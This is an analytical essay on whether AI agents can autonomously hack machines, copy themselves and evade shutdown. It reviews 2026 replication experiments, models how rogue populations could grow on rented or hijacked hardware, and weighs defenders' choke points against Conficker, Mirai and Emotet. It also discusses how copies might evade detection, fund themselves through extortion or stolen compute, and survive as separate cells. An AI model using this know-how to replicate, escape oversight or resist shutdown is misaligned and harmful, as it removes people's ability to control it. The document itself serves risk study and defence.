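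In one test, an agent running on a model with 9 billion parameters had to get a language model working on nine types of hardware, and it succeeded on eight. *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that the agent ran on Qwen3.5-9B and had to install Llama 3.1 8B on machines that included a Mac, a hobbyist's circuit board and a computer with a gaming graphics card. The agent read the error messages and wrote its own installation scripts. Because it was installing a different model from the one it ran on, the test measured set-up skill and involved no self-copying.

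Agents also got better at set-up, with no change to their weights, when they could leave notes for later copies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that the first generation succeeded 45% of the time and later generations up to 84%.

In another experiment, Zhou and Freeman bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, so the researchers divided the model among all fifteen. The model ran at 0.39 tokens a second, or about 21 minutes for a page of 500 tokens. Guan and colleagues' worm needed hundreds of answers from its model for each machine it attacked. If an attack took 300 answers of 200 tokens each, the TV boxes would need about 43 hours just to write them. The experiment shows that this hardware can hold a useful model,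 but because the researchers divided the model themselves, it doesn't show that an AI system could install one on it.

A model small enough to run on a single cheap device may not be much use to a worm. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) describes trying a Google model with 1 billion parameters on the small computer that runs part of his house. He gave it three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It followed the rules, but then tried to switch on a garage light that doesn't exist. This was one evening's test of a very weak model, but it illustrates that getting a model to run on a small device is much easier than getting one to run there that can plan an attack.

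The experiment closest to full replication used eight cloud machines set up to behave like Android devices, behind a firewall. An agent had to find the other machines, copy a model to them and get it running. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model that completed the whole process. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and, according to 华尔街见闻, seven in the remaining trial.

GLM-5.2 installed a model with 8 billion parameters rather than a copy of itself. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the simulated devices were too small for it. Smaller models in the tests could do individual steps but couldn't link them together, so the installed copies probably couldn't have kept spreading on their own. Switching off GLM-5.2's server would have stopped the spread.

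Zhou and Freeman acknowledged these limits, and Saxton quotes them as saying "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Their warning depends on a forecast, which they call a rough estimate, that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. A small model that did so would remove the need for a separate server, but matching GLM-5.2 on this test would show only that it could enter unsecured machines.

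### Objections to the experiments

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, thought the Anthropic study did not show what its title suggests. Nolan reports that he pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no password. Kurtzer wrote that "the experiment was engineered to succeed" and that even then it hadn't demonstrated the headline claim. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and a writer at *The Register*. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick was more sympathetic and called the study a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

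Kurtzer is right that the test lacked a password. Zhou and Freeman left a port open on every device so an agent could connect without logging in, and they say this makes their result an upper bound on real-world success. But Palisade's agents and the Toronto worm had to break in, and they succeeded. Criminals have also hijacked cheap devices in large numbers without AI. 华尔街见闻 mentions Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices that exceeded two million at its peak, most of them off-brand TV boxes and cheap routers. The open port therefore makes the test unrealistic, but perhaps less so than it would in a test on a bank's computers.

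The separate server is a more serious problem for the claim about household devices, because shutting it down would stop every copy that depends on it. Palisade's Qwen copies each had their own weights and needed nothing from outside, but they ran on data-centre chips. The copies that relied on a server ran on simulated cheap hardware, so the experiments don't show independent copies spreading through real TV boxes.

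Copying a model also creates a lot of network traffic, which defenders might notice. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B are about 119 gigabytes. Sending them takes 16 minutes at one gigabit per second and more than 13 hours over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second. Palisade replies in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that companies working with AI routinely move files like this, and that its agents used several transfer methods, so defenders couldn't look for just one. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion.

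This reply works better for some victims than others. A dental clinic has no ordinary reason to receive 119 gigabytes of model weights, and the ten-day figure covers intrusions in general, many of which are much less conspicuous. But the traffic should become less of a problem as models get smaller. Saxton's tiny model was a 768-megabyte file, and although it was useless for this purpose, the models that are good enough are also shrinking. The Toronto worm already avoids most of the problem because it sends the weights only to machines with powerful chips.

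The most serious objection is that no defender in any of the three studies was trying to find and remove the copies. The Toronto worm left regular traces, such as its own keys on the machines it captured, and Guan and colleagues say that security software could look for these. They deliberately left out any ability to hide, and they expect that an attacker could use the same model to work out how to evade detection. That is plausible, since hiding seems no harder than some of what the worm did, but it is a prediction. The dental clinics might have nobody watching their network, so an undefended test may not be so unrealistic for them, but a hosting company with a security team is a very different target.

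The instructions to spread matter for judging whether an AI system would replicate on its own initiative, but much less for judging the risk of misuse, because the extortionist would give his worm the same instructions.

### Skills that the experiments tested apart

In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report judged that AI systems did not yet have the capabilities that loss of control would require. Later experiments have made much of the evidence available then out of date. In these experiments, open-weight models broke into machines, installed themselves and produced copies that did the same, and a worm built on a small model spread for a week without help. But for loss of control, the copies must also be extremely costly or impossible to stop, and the experiments didn't test that. The judgement may still be correct, but AI systems are now closer to having the required capabilities.

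Earning money is another gap. The Palisade and Toronto agents took over computers without paying for them, and Anthropic's agents already had a network of machines available. In 2023, one of Kinniment and colleagues' agents created a Bitcoin wallet but couldn't find its credentials, and none of the others got that far. RepliBench tested whether models could obtain resources, but its published results are for models from early 2025. A worm that steals its computers doesn't need an income, so this gap matters more for the translation agent, which rents its servers and has to satisfy the companies that own them.

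Success at each part separately also wouldn't guarantee success at all of them together, because the parts can interfere. An agent that sends its weights slowly to avoid notice will make fewer copies. One that opens bank accounts to collect its earnings gives investigators a trail, and one that steals computers gives their owners a reason to look for it. The table lists the best evidence from these experiments on each part of ARA. Its last row covers defenders, whom the 2023 definition doesn't mention.

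| Part of ARA | Best evidence | What the researchers supplied or left out |
|---|---|---|
| Earning an income | Black and colleagues tested ways of obtaining resources; identity checks were a weak spot for models of early 2025 | None of the three 2026 studies required an agent to earn anything |
| Obtaining more computing power | Guan and colleagues' worm took full control of 23.1 of 33 machines on average | Every machine had a planted flaw, and the worm stole its computing power instead of buying it |
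| Installing its weights and software on new machines | In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in 33% of runs and once along a chain of three new machines | The agent knew the target's address, and each target had a suitable chip |
| Improving itself | Zhou and Freeman's agents set up models more reliably with notes from earlier copies; the Toronto worm sometimes rewrote its own code | The weights stayed the same in both studies |
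| Noticing failure and changing plan | Guan and colleagues' worm tried new attacks after failures and used flaws that became public after its model's training | The harness forced the model to give up on failing approaches |
| Doing all of this while defenders try to remove it | None of these experiments | The 2026 studies had no active defenders, and none combined earning money with copying |

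## Whether a replicating population could pay for itself and grow

An agent that can copy itself may still not produce a lasting population, because copies disappear when hosting companies close accounts, owners wipe their computers, or money runs out. A population that rents its machines has to earn enough to replace the copies it loses. One that hijacks machines needs no income, but it has to keep finding devices it can break into.

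### Growth on rented machines

Suppose each copy of the translation agent earns r dollars an hour and costs c dollars an hour to run. Setting up a new copy costs K dollars, which covers a deposit, a new account and the attempts that fail. Copies vanish at rate d, the fraction of the population lost each hour. If the agents spend all their profit on copying, N copies have N(r − c) dollars an hour to spend, which buys N(r − c)/K new copies, while dN old ones disappear. The hourly growth rate is therefore

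g = (r − c)/K − d,

and while g stays constant and positive, the population doubles every 0.693/g hours.

In an invented example, an agent earns $20 an hour, rents a machine with eight data-centre chips for $16 an hour, and pays $2,000 to set up each new copy. Each copy therefore needs 500 hours, about three weeks, to earn enough for another. If no copies are lost, the population grows by 0.2% an hour and doubles in about 347 hours, or 14 days. It shrinks if copies survive for less than 500 hours on average.

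If the agent's earnings fall by 15%, from $20 to $17 an hour, the margin drops from $4 to $1 and the doubling time rises to 58 days. Copies then have to survive for an average of 2,000 hours, or nearly twelve weeks, which makes the population far easier to wipe out.

The four hundred translation agents started as one copy a year earlier, so their number doubled about every 42 days. With a $4 margin, that growth rate would mean each copy lasted about a month on average. If no copies had vanished, there would be about 41 million of them after a year, earning $7 trillion a year. Nobody needs that much translation, so the agents would have had to cut their prices long before then. The formula describes early growth and can't be used to predict where growth stops.

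A population that grows on average can also die out by chance. If copies appear and vanish independently at random, such a population starting from one copy dies out with probability d divided by (r − c)/K, which is about two in three for the translation agent. Starting from ten copies, the probability falls to about 1.5%. A population started from one copy in a careless experiment would probably die out, but if thousands of people tried this, some of the populations would survive.

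Qu and colleagues treat covering costs and outpacing shutdowns as separate stages on the way to an independent agent. An agent at the earlier stage expects enough revenue to cover its model, tools, servers, payment fees and failed attempts, and by the later stage it also starts copies faster than other people shut them down. The growth formula links the two stages because profit pays for the copies. An agent that only breaks even can keep its server indefinitely but can't afford a new one after a shutdown, so a population of such agents would slowly disappear.

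Qu and colleagues also describe an arrangement in which each copy keeps a wallet for its own expenses and sends part of its surplus to its developer as a tax. If the developer took half the surplus, each copy would have half as much to spend on copying, and in the worked case would have to survive 1,000 hours instead of 500. The tax would therefore slow the spread, at least until some copies stopped paying it and multiplied faster than the others.

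### What an agent can earn unaided

There is very little evidence on r. The most concrete case Qu and colleagues cite is an agent that wrote and published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about $1.19 an hour. They also mention that the model MiniMax M2.5 costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations. If the blogging agent had run that cheaply, it would have made 19 cents an hour and taken over fourteen months to save $2,000 for a new copy, so it would need a much cheaper way to copy itself. The $200 figure also comes from one person's report about one week, and people seldom write about agents that earned nothing.

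Agents have since become much better at paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent did so on 2.5% of projects in 2025, and Qu and colleagues relied on that figure when they called economic self-sufficiency difficult. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the model's launch page in November 2026.

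Raising an agent's success rate from 2.5% to 41.3% can turn a loss into a profit. Suppose a project pays $50 if the client accepts the work, and each attempt costs the agent $20 in computing. On average, the agent would lose $18.75 per attempt at the lower rate and gain 65 cents at the higher one. It would break even at 40%, and each further percentage point would add 50 cents per attempt.

But the index measures the quality of the work, and a real freelancer also has to find clients, get past identity checks and collect payment. Clients who rejected more than half of an agent's work would soon stop hiring it. Fable's weights are also private, so a replicating population would have to use an open-weight model or steal a better one. The growth formula requires revenue and running costs to be measured together, and Qu and colleagues point out that no thorough benchmark does this. The 2026 evidence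 makes a small positive margin plausible for some kinds of work, but nobody seems to have published a test in which an agent supported itself for months without a human's account or reputation.

### Competition from agents that companies run

A commenter on Segerie's essay argued that even a capable agent would soon lose its profit margin. Before any agent can replicate autonomously, companies will run supervised agents that do nearly the same thing. When a company's agent makes money, the company will rent more servers, let the agent learn from its results, and let it set up the servers because that work is tedious. Competition among such companies then lowers the price of AI services, or raises the price of computing power, until the two are equal. In the formula, r − c falls to zero and the population shrinks at rate d.

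The prediction that margins fall to exactly zero is too strong, because companies also have to recover their set-up costs. Suppose a company can set up an agent for $200 and run it for 10,000 hours, so it needs a margin of two cents an hour. An outlaw copy that costs $2,000 to set up and lasts 2,000 hours needs a margin of $1 an hour. If both pay $16 an hour for the machine, the company can charge $16.02 while the outlaw needs $17. Companies will keep entering the market while the price is above $16.02, and once it falls below $17, outlaw copies can't earn enough to replace themselves and their population shrinks. The argument therefore doesn't require margins to reach zero, as long as outlaws have higher costs than companies.

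The gap in this example is 98 cents an hour, but the company also has to pay for taxes, staff, lawyers and insurance. If those come to more than 98 cents per agent per hour, the outlaw can undercut the company and still grow. If people find and remove outlaw copies every 500 hours, however, the copies need to earn $20 an hour, and those savings seem unlikely to make up the difference. Competition limits how much harassment an honest outlaw business can survive, but it does not prove that such a business is impossible.

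The argument mostly doesn't apply to crime. A ransom depends on how badly a dental clinic needs its records, and legitimate companies don't compete to lower it. Suppose each copy attacks one clinic a week, with the same 6% chance of success as the extortionist earlier, and a successful attack brings in $100,000. Each copy's expected income is then $6,000 a week, or about $36 an hour. About $20 an hour is left after rent, five times the margin in the translation case, and without losses the population would double in three days.

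This income is very uneven. Out of a hundred attacks, 94 bring in nothing, and a copy that earns nothing for a week still owes $2,688 in rent, so the copies would need savings or a shared fund. They would also compete with other criminals who have agents, and clinics that have just paid a ransom tend to buy better backups. Extortion also gives the police a reason to look for the copies, so r and d would rise together.

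The argument applies even less if agents steal their computing power, because c falls to almost nothing. Even the agent that earned $1.19 an hour from blog posts becomes profitable if someone else pays for its server. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) cites cryptojacking, in which criminals mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines, as a precedent. It also mentions stolen access keys, which would let agents run more agents on a commercial model at someone else's expense. That would work only until the owner noticed the bill or the provider cancelled the key.

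### Growth on hijacked machines

Guan and colleagues describe the attacker's marginal cost per infection as zero, since captured machines power the worm. An infection still takes time, and each one leaves fewer machines to infect. A standard way to represent this borrows from the study of epidemics. Let V be the number of vulnerable devices the worm can reach and I the number it currently controls. Let a be the number of new devices that each infected one captures per day when nearly all are still free, and let d now be the fraction that owners clean per day. Then

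dI/dt = aI(1 − I/V) − dI.

At first the infection grows at a rate of a − d. As the number of infected devices, I, gets larger, more of the worm's attacks hit devices it already controls. If a is greater than d, the infection levels off at V(1 − d/a).

Suppose V is two million, roughly the number of devices in the Kimwolf network at its peak, and the number of infected devices would at first double every three days if nobody cleaned them. Without any cleaning, a worm that started on one device would control a million in about nine weeks. If owners cleaned their devices after 30 days on average, it would level off at about 1.7 million. If they took five days, it would level off at about 270,000, and if they took less than about 4.3 days, it would die out.

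In this model, a cleaned device can be infected again. With an ordinary worm, owners can prevent that by repairing the flaw it uses, which reduces V. The Toronto worm could also use newly announced flaws, so each announcement might add devices back to V, and the worm might never run out of targets.

Adaptive worms spread much more slowly than conventional ones, though. WannaCry, a conventional worm, reached hundreds of thousands of machines within days in 2017, which takes about 18 doublings. The Toronto worm spread from one machine to an average of 20 more in a week, doubling about every 1.6 days, on a network where every machine had a flaw. It is slower because it has to work out what to do on each machine, whereas a conventional worm follows preset instructions.

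### Thirty-four thousand tokens a day

Zhou and Freeman estimate that a small replicator on household devices might double within days. That would be demanding, judging by their experiment with fifteen TV boxes, which together produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day. An attack that needed 60,000 tokens, the illustrative figure used earlier, would take them almost two days.

But the fifteen boxes make up only one copy of the model. To double, that copy has to capture fifteen more. If every capture took 60,000 tokens, a doubling would take almost four weeks. To double in three days, the worm would have to use fewer than 7,000 tokens per box, which would leave few for working out a new attack.

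It could manage this if the boxes were alike. Suppose the first box takes 60,000 tokens and the agent writes down what worked, so that each of the other fourteen takes only 3,000. The total is 102,000 tokens, or three days of output. Cheap TV boxes often are alike, since one manufacturer may sell the same hardware under many names. Doubling in days is therefore possible on this hardware if the agent can reuse what it has learned for most infections, but unlikely if it has to work out a new attack for each device. The ability to work out new attacks makes an AI worm unusual, but using it takes many tokens, which slow hardware needs days to generate.

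The calculation leaves out the time the model needs to read error messages and scan results, which are often longer than what it writes. It also assumes the boxes stay on. If each is available 95% of the time, independently of the others, all fifteen are available at once only 46% of the time, so the worm would need spares. A smaller model on a single device would avoid this problem and run faster. Zhou and Freeman's estimate is about small models in general, so the TV boxes are a hard case for it. No experiment has measured the doubling time on real household devices.

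### Whether numbers make up for weakness

In both growth models so far, each copy is as capable alone as in a crowd. Crawley and Tanaka examine what happens if copies get better at breaking in by working together. Ecologists call a similar pattern in animals the strong Allee effect, in which a small group dies out but a large one thrives.

In their model, the whole population makes one joint attempt to gain resources in each period. If it succeeds, every member adds κ new agents on average. Whether or not it succeeds, a fraction μ of the population disappears. The population grows when the chance of success, p, is greater than μ/κ. If agents worked alone, p would be the same for any number of them, so adding agents could never turn decline into growth. With cooperation, the chance for N agents is

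p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β),

where p₀ is the success rate of a group of size N₀ that someone has tested, and β measures how much the agents gain from working together. Doubling the group multiplies its chance of failure by 2^(−β).

In their example, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time but needs to succeed 20% of the time to sustain itself. They set β at 0.035, so each doubling of the group reduces its failure rate by only about 2.4%, but a group of more than about 463 agents would still grow. A developer could therefore test 16 agents, see a population heading for extinction, and then release 500 of the same agents, whose population would grow.

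The threshold is extremely sensitive to β. Doubling β would lower it to 86 agents, and halving β would raise it to about 13,400. Crawley and Tanaka have no measurement of β for any task that resembles replication. They cite OpenAI's published results on teams of agents doing security-related tasks, which stop at 16 agents, although OpenAI ran about 10,000 at once on a mathematics problem. They present their work as a toy theory and don't claim that any current population is near a threshold.

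The result also depends heavily on the assumption that a success adds agents in proportion to the group's size. That makes sense if the group finds a flaw that every member can then use separately. But if the group breaks into one company with room for 50 more agents, a success adds 50 agents however large the group is. Losses still rise with N, so the population levels off. Larger groups may also be easier to detect, which would raise μ.

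The model has no limit on resources either, as Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge. With the ceiling V from the infection model added, a population that needs 463 members before it can grow will never grow on a network with room for 33, whatever its members do. It would have to arrive with enough members already, and the most likely source of hundreds of cooperating agents is a company that launched them together, as OpenAI did in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. A lone translator with one agent would start below any such threshold.

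### Running a model as large as the best ones

Small models may be able to spread, but the most capable models are very large. Watkins, a sceptical expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, says it is "not currently feasible" for a model as powerful as Mythos to replicate itself because it needs so many resources.

A participant in the forum discussion of Segerie's essay tried to work out whether outlaws could run a very large model on ordinary rented machines. The calculation assumes a model with 10 trillion parameters, a quarter of which are used for any given token. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up about ten terabytes. The assumed size is deliberately large, as Nolan reports that some frontier models may have upwards of 5 trillion parameters. A server with eight H100 chips, which are common in data centres, has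 640 gigabytes of memory, so twenty servers could hold the model if each stored a slice.

Inside a data centre, special cables connect such machines. Outlaws might have to rent them in different places, so the connection between them could become the bottleneck. Each server only has to pass about 32 kilobytes of intermediate results per token to the next one, so a link that carries one gigabyte a second could handle at most about 30,000 tokens a second. The estimate halves that to 15,000 to allow for inefficiency. At that speed, each server would use 20–25% of its capacity to do about 250 billion operations per token.

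The participant called this borderline, saying it "probably works but not obviously". A worse connection, or a model that uses a smaller share of its parameters for each token, would leave the chips idle longer. The calculation used chips that were current in 2024.

At $2 per chip per hour, the twenty servers would cost $320 an hour. If the outlaws kept the model fully busy, it would produce 15,000 tokens a second, at about $6 per million. That is enough for 300 agents using 50 tokens a second each. If only one agent used the model, the hourly bill would be the same, but a million tokens would cost about $1,800. A very large model therefore suits a population that is already large and willing to depend on a shared set of servers.

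A 10-trillion-parameter model would need nearly 5,800 TV boxes at the ratio in Zhou and Freeman's test, and it would run far too slowly to be useful. So Watkins is right about household devices, but less clearly right about rented servers. A population with a few million dollars a year could probably rent enough servers to run a model of this size, but it would also need the weights, which would be harder to get.

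### How far behind the developers

To stay relevant, Ngo's outlaws would have to match the developer of a frontier model, which takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. In October 2025, Anthropic announced a deal with Google for up to a million AI chips, which was expected to bring more than a gigawatt of computing capacity online during 2026. Anthropic already had capacity from other suppliers, so this is a low estimate of what a leading developer has now.

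An eight-chip H100 server draws about ten kilowatts, so a gigawatt could power roughly 100,000 of them. Starting from one server, the rented population in the worked case would need almost 17 doublings to reach that number. With no losses and an unchanging margin, that takes about eight months, or almost two years at the translation agent's slower pace. Those times are less alarming given how large the business would be by then. It would be taking in $17.5 billion a year and paying $14 billion of it in rent, which police, tax authorities and the companies renting out the servers would notice. It would also need customers to keep paying $20 an hour for each server's work after the supply had grown 100,000-fold.

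Wijk didn't expect rogue systems to obtain even 5% of the world's AI chips, and he expected their position to worsen as manufacturers made better chips and handled them more carefully. A million hijacked TV boxes would add little computing power. At fifteen boxes per copy, they could run about 67,000 slow copies of a 26-billion-parameter model, producing about 26,000 tokens a second in total. The twenty servers in the forum estimate would produce more than half as many tokens a second from a model almost 400 times the size.

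### Surviving, doing damage and keeping pace

People who say a replicating population "could grow" may mean that it could survive, do serious damage, or keep pace with the leading developers. These outcomes require very different amounts of computing power.

To survive, a population only has to replace the copies it loses. A few dozen machines and a small margin may be enough if nobody is looking hard for the copies, and a worm on neglected devices may need no margin. Current open-weight models are probably close to this threshold on hijacked machines, judging by the Palisade and Toronto experiments, which had no defenders. Surviving on rented machines through honest earnings looks harder, because it requires months of reliable income, which nobody has demonstrated.

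A replicating population that has to hide cannot keep pace with the developers. It would need about a gigawatt of good chips, and more each year. These obstacles are physical and financial, so a cleverer agent helps less than one might expect, unless it is clever enough to take over a developer's own machines.

The threshold for serious damage lies between these two, and it depends much more on what the copies attack than on how many there are. Guan and colleagues note that NotPetya, another 2017 worm, caused over $10 billion in damage and that WannaCry disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Neither worm earned money, ran a language model or kept up with new research. A population of mediocre agents could do comparable harm if it got into enough hospitals' systems, even while falling further behind the leading developers every month.

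Outsiders have the most influence over the survival threshold, because they largely determine how long a copy lasts. At a $4 margin, a population whose copies last four weeks on average will grow, while one whose copies last two weeks will disappear, even if the agents are equally skilled and earn the same amount.

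## Whether replicating AI could be shut down

People who disagree about whether a replicating AI could be shut down often mean different things by "shut down". A hosting company can stop one copy within minutes once it knows which account to close. Limiting the population means removing copies faster than new ones appear, or at least keeping their number tolerably low. Removing every copy is much harder, because a single remaining copy can start replicating again.

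In the earlier example, a translation agent needed 500 hours to earn the price of a new copy. If hosting companies closed such agents' accounts after 250 hours on average, the population would halve every two weeks, and four hundred agents would dwindle to about one in four months. The companies would not have to find all the agents at once, but they would have to keep closing accounts throughout that time. An unused copy on somebody's disk would still survive, as would the published weights, so Segerie's irreversibility argument has some force even if defenders do everything right.

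### Who can cut a copy off

An agent that copies only its text files needs a company to run the model for it. That company can stop every copy that uses a particular access key by cancelling the key. *Personality self-replicators* nevertheless expects such agents to be about as hard to shut down as computer viruses. One likely reason is that their requests look much like those of legitimate agents running the same open-source software. If an open-weight model is capable enough for the agents, many companies can sell them access to it, so one company's refusal may achieve little.

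When a copy runs an open-weight model itself, the developer can't stop it, and the first company that can is the one renting out the server. Qu and colleagues call the agent's dependence on this company a choke point, because closing the account stops the agent however much money it has. The agent avoids this only when it can lose any one server and keep running. Searching servers for the model file wouldn't help a hosting company much, since honest customers run the same file. The company can check who its customers are, but in 2024 some didn't. One participant in the discussion of Segerie's essay had rented three servers with eight H100 chips each the week before, without any identity check.

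Qu and colleagues point out that no bank or government can freeze a cryptocurrency wallet the way a bank can freeze an account, because whoever holds the key controls the money. But an AI that pays with cryptocurrency still needs someone to sell it computing power, and governments can require sellers to identify their customers. It makes little difference whether the model's weights were stolen or openly released, since a copy has to pay for computing power either way. Blocking payments would not stop a worm that runs on hijacked machines, because it doesn't pay for them.

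Chip owners can shut down a copy if they notice it running on their hardware. Governments could also treat advanced chips a little like fissile material, by recording sales, tracking stocks and requiring chips to report their location. Such controls would work best against very large models, which need many advanced chips. A small open-weight model can run on a gaming computer, which is much harder to track. Household devices are even harder to police, but they provide very little computing power. *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a network the size of Kimwolf, which has two million devices, would have about the computing power of 40 H100 chips. Renting that many chips would cost $80 an hour at the rate of $2 per chip used earlier.

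Anthropic's researchers expect a spreading model to send large files between devices that don't normally communicate, which internet providers could detect. Stanciuc reports that the providers could then quarantine the infected customers. Live Science describes a similar advantage for companies that monitor their own networks. Zhou and Freeman note that a worm could also download its weights again from a public library of models. The library's operator could then remove the file, but legitimate users would also lose access to the model.

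A developer that keeps its weights private can cut off every copy that relies on its service. For an open-weight model, that power is divided among hosting companies, sellers, chip owners and internet providers in many countries. Each of them may see only a few copies.

### A hundred separate cells

In the same discussion, Wijk argued that human-level rogue systems might be hard to shut down completely, even if the world made a concerted effort. Large numbers of untracked chips are spread around the world in gaming computers and data centres. If the United States and its allies bought up or confiscated gaming chips in bulk, other countries might keep laxer rules, perhaps to attract AI researchers who disliked the strict ones. Copies of an AI could also work as dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security. Wijk compared them to insurgencies and hacker networks, which governments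 have found very hard to eliminate even at great expense.

The arithmetic of separate cells supports Wijk's view. Suppose there are a hundred cells, investigators have a 95% chance of finding each one, and finding one doesn't help them find another. They would find about 95 cells on average, but would have only a 0.6% chance of finding all hundred. To have an even chance of finding them all, they would need a 99.3% chance of finding each one.

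But cells that run the same model may not be so independent, because they are likely to solve problems in similar ways and so make similar mistakes. In the extreme case, where whatever exposes one cell exposes all the others, the investigators' chance of finding all hundred returns to 95%. Wijk's argument therefore depends on the systems being good at differing from one another, which is a more specific skill than being good at hiding.

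Wijk still thought it was certainly possible to limit the scale of rogue systems, and he expected the world to keep them away from most of its chips. He did not think the skills needed to survive would be enough for a system to take over, or even to do significant damage. That would probably take much greater abilities, far more resources, or an existing position somewhere important, such as in the military.

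Ngo answered that the more work the copies do, the more exposed they are. He also thought it would be hard to stop them from earning money through crime, but relatively easy to stop them from spending it on computing power. Greenblatt doubted that stopping the spending would be easy, because it would mean policing everyone who buys or rents an ordinary eight-chip server.

Wijk and Ngo could both be right, because Ngo's argument is mostly about limiting the population, while Wijk's is about removing all of it. In the example, finding 95 of the hundred cells is a great success by Ngo's standard and a failure by Wijk's. The five remaining cells would matter most if they could do serious harm by themselves, or if governments were trying to slow AI development and the surviving cells kept improving.

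### Conficker, Mirai and Emotet

Botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, offer a test of both arguments. The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008, a month after Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it first used. It infected between five and fifteen million Windows computers. Every day, each one checked a new list of 250 web addresses for instructions. Security companies, Microsoft and the organisations that manage internet addresses began registering or blocking those addresses before the worm's operators could use them. The operators then released a version that drew on 50,000 addresses a day, and the coalition blocked most of those too.

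The coalition largely cut the operators off from their botnet, but it didn't clean the computers. About a million were still infected six years later, down from a peak of ten million, so the number halved roughly every two years even though the repair was free and available from the start.

The Mirai malware spread in 2016 through cameras, routers and other household devices by trying about sixty factory-set passwords. The number of infected devices doubled every 75 minutes at first and peaked at around 600,000. In October 2016, attackers used infected devices to overload a company that directs internet traffic, and much of the United States lost access to sites such as Twitter and Netflix for several hours. The FBI identified the three young men who had created Mirai, and they pleaded guilty the following year. But one of them had already published the code, and other people used it to make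 their own versions. Security companies were still finding new versions years after the convictions.

Emotet was a criminal business that broke into computers and sold access to other gangs. In January 2021, police from eight countries took over its control servers. Emotet had infected more than 1.6 million computers in the previous ten months. The police used the servers to send an update that deleted Emotet from infected machines in April. By November it was back, because people behind it still had the code and another gang's botnet helped to install it. By March 2022, researchers counted about 130,000 infected machines. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first includes every computer infected over ten months, but the new botnet was evidently much smaller.

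All three botnets support Wijk's view that removing every copy is hard, since nobody got rid of any of them for good at the first attempt. They also give Ngo some support, because exposure had consequences for two of them. Conficker's operators had millions of machines but did little with them, partly because so many people were watching, and Mirai's largest attacks brought in the FBI. But exposure can take a long time to have consequences. Emotet appeared in 2014 and did extensive damage before the police took it down seven years later.

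A single person has sometimes stopped a worm almost everywhere. *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026) recounts how the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who blogs as MalwareTech, stopped WannaCry in 2017. Before doing anything else, the worm checked for a certain web address and quit if the address worked, so Hutchins registered it. WannaCry's creators had left in this off switch by mistake, and the next worm can't be counted on to have one.

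### What changes when the worm carries a model

An AI worm will be able to survive on neglected machines as easily as Conficker did. The most important difference is that it won't need instructions. Conficker and Emotet depended on orders from people, so defenders could make an infected computer nearly harmless by cutting off those orders, without cleaning it. A copy with its own model can choose its next step alone, so cutting it off from its author would achieve nothing. Defenders would have to find the copy itself.

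Some replicating AI depends on a small number of machines, which makes it easier to shut down. If defenders found and shut down the few machines that run the Toronto worm's model, the copies on all the others would stop working, at least until the worm captured another machine that could run the model. An agent that relies on a hosted model has a similar weakness.

The size of AI models also favours defenders, because it slows copying. Mirai's program took up well under a megabyte. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up eight gigabytes and needs almost an hour to upload from a home connection at 20 megabits per second. Stanciuc reports that each copy would probably take a day or more to make another. Growing from one device to 600,000 takes about 19 doublings. That would take one day at Mirai's initial pace, but almost three weeks at one doubling a day, which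 is long enough for internet providers to agree on what to look for.

An AI worm is better able to respond to defenders than earlier worms were. Mirai could do nothing about a changed password. Conficker's operators responded by raising the number of addresses, but people had to write the new version and get it onto the infected machines. An agent could make such a change by itself, and different copies might make different changes. In an interview in eNCA's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026), Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto team, said that defenders now have to anticipate every flaw a device might have, including its owner's mistakes, such as using one password for several services.

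Papernot also expects AI worms to reach computers that human attackers never had time to target, such as the one in a corner coffee shop. A worm could then use that computer to attack something more valuable. Defenders would therefore have to search more computers, including ones that nobody monitors.

The net effect of these differences is hard to judge because the replication tests had no active defenders. For the household devices of 2026, slow copying and the limited skill of small models probably matter more than an AI's ability to adapt. That could change quickly, since models are getting smaller and more capable while owners install software fixes about as slowly as they did in 2008.

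### Emergency measures

Governments might consider much more drastic action if a replicating AI threatened a catastrophe. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three things the United States could conceivably do alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. Vermeer, a researcher at RAND, assumes an extreme case in which the AI has spread around the world, can survive without people to maintain its machines, and endangers humanity or the US government. The translation agents do not resemble this case at all. If an AI's location is known, Vermeer thinks a more local measure, such as cutting power to a group of data centres, would probably be better.

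The first option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space. The resulting electromagnetic pulse could reach 50,000 volts per metre on the ground, enough to induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna and destroy the small electronics attached to it. But a windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. Each detonation would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 detonations and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover.

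The side effects could do more harm than the AI. The pulses could wreck power grids that people need to survive and fight back, while an AI with shielded machines or good backups kept running. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like the start of a nuclear attack and might retaliate with nuclear weapons. Vermeer concludes that the option is probably not viable.

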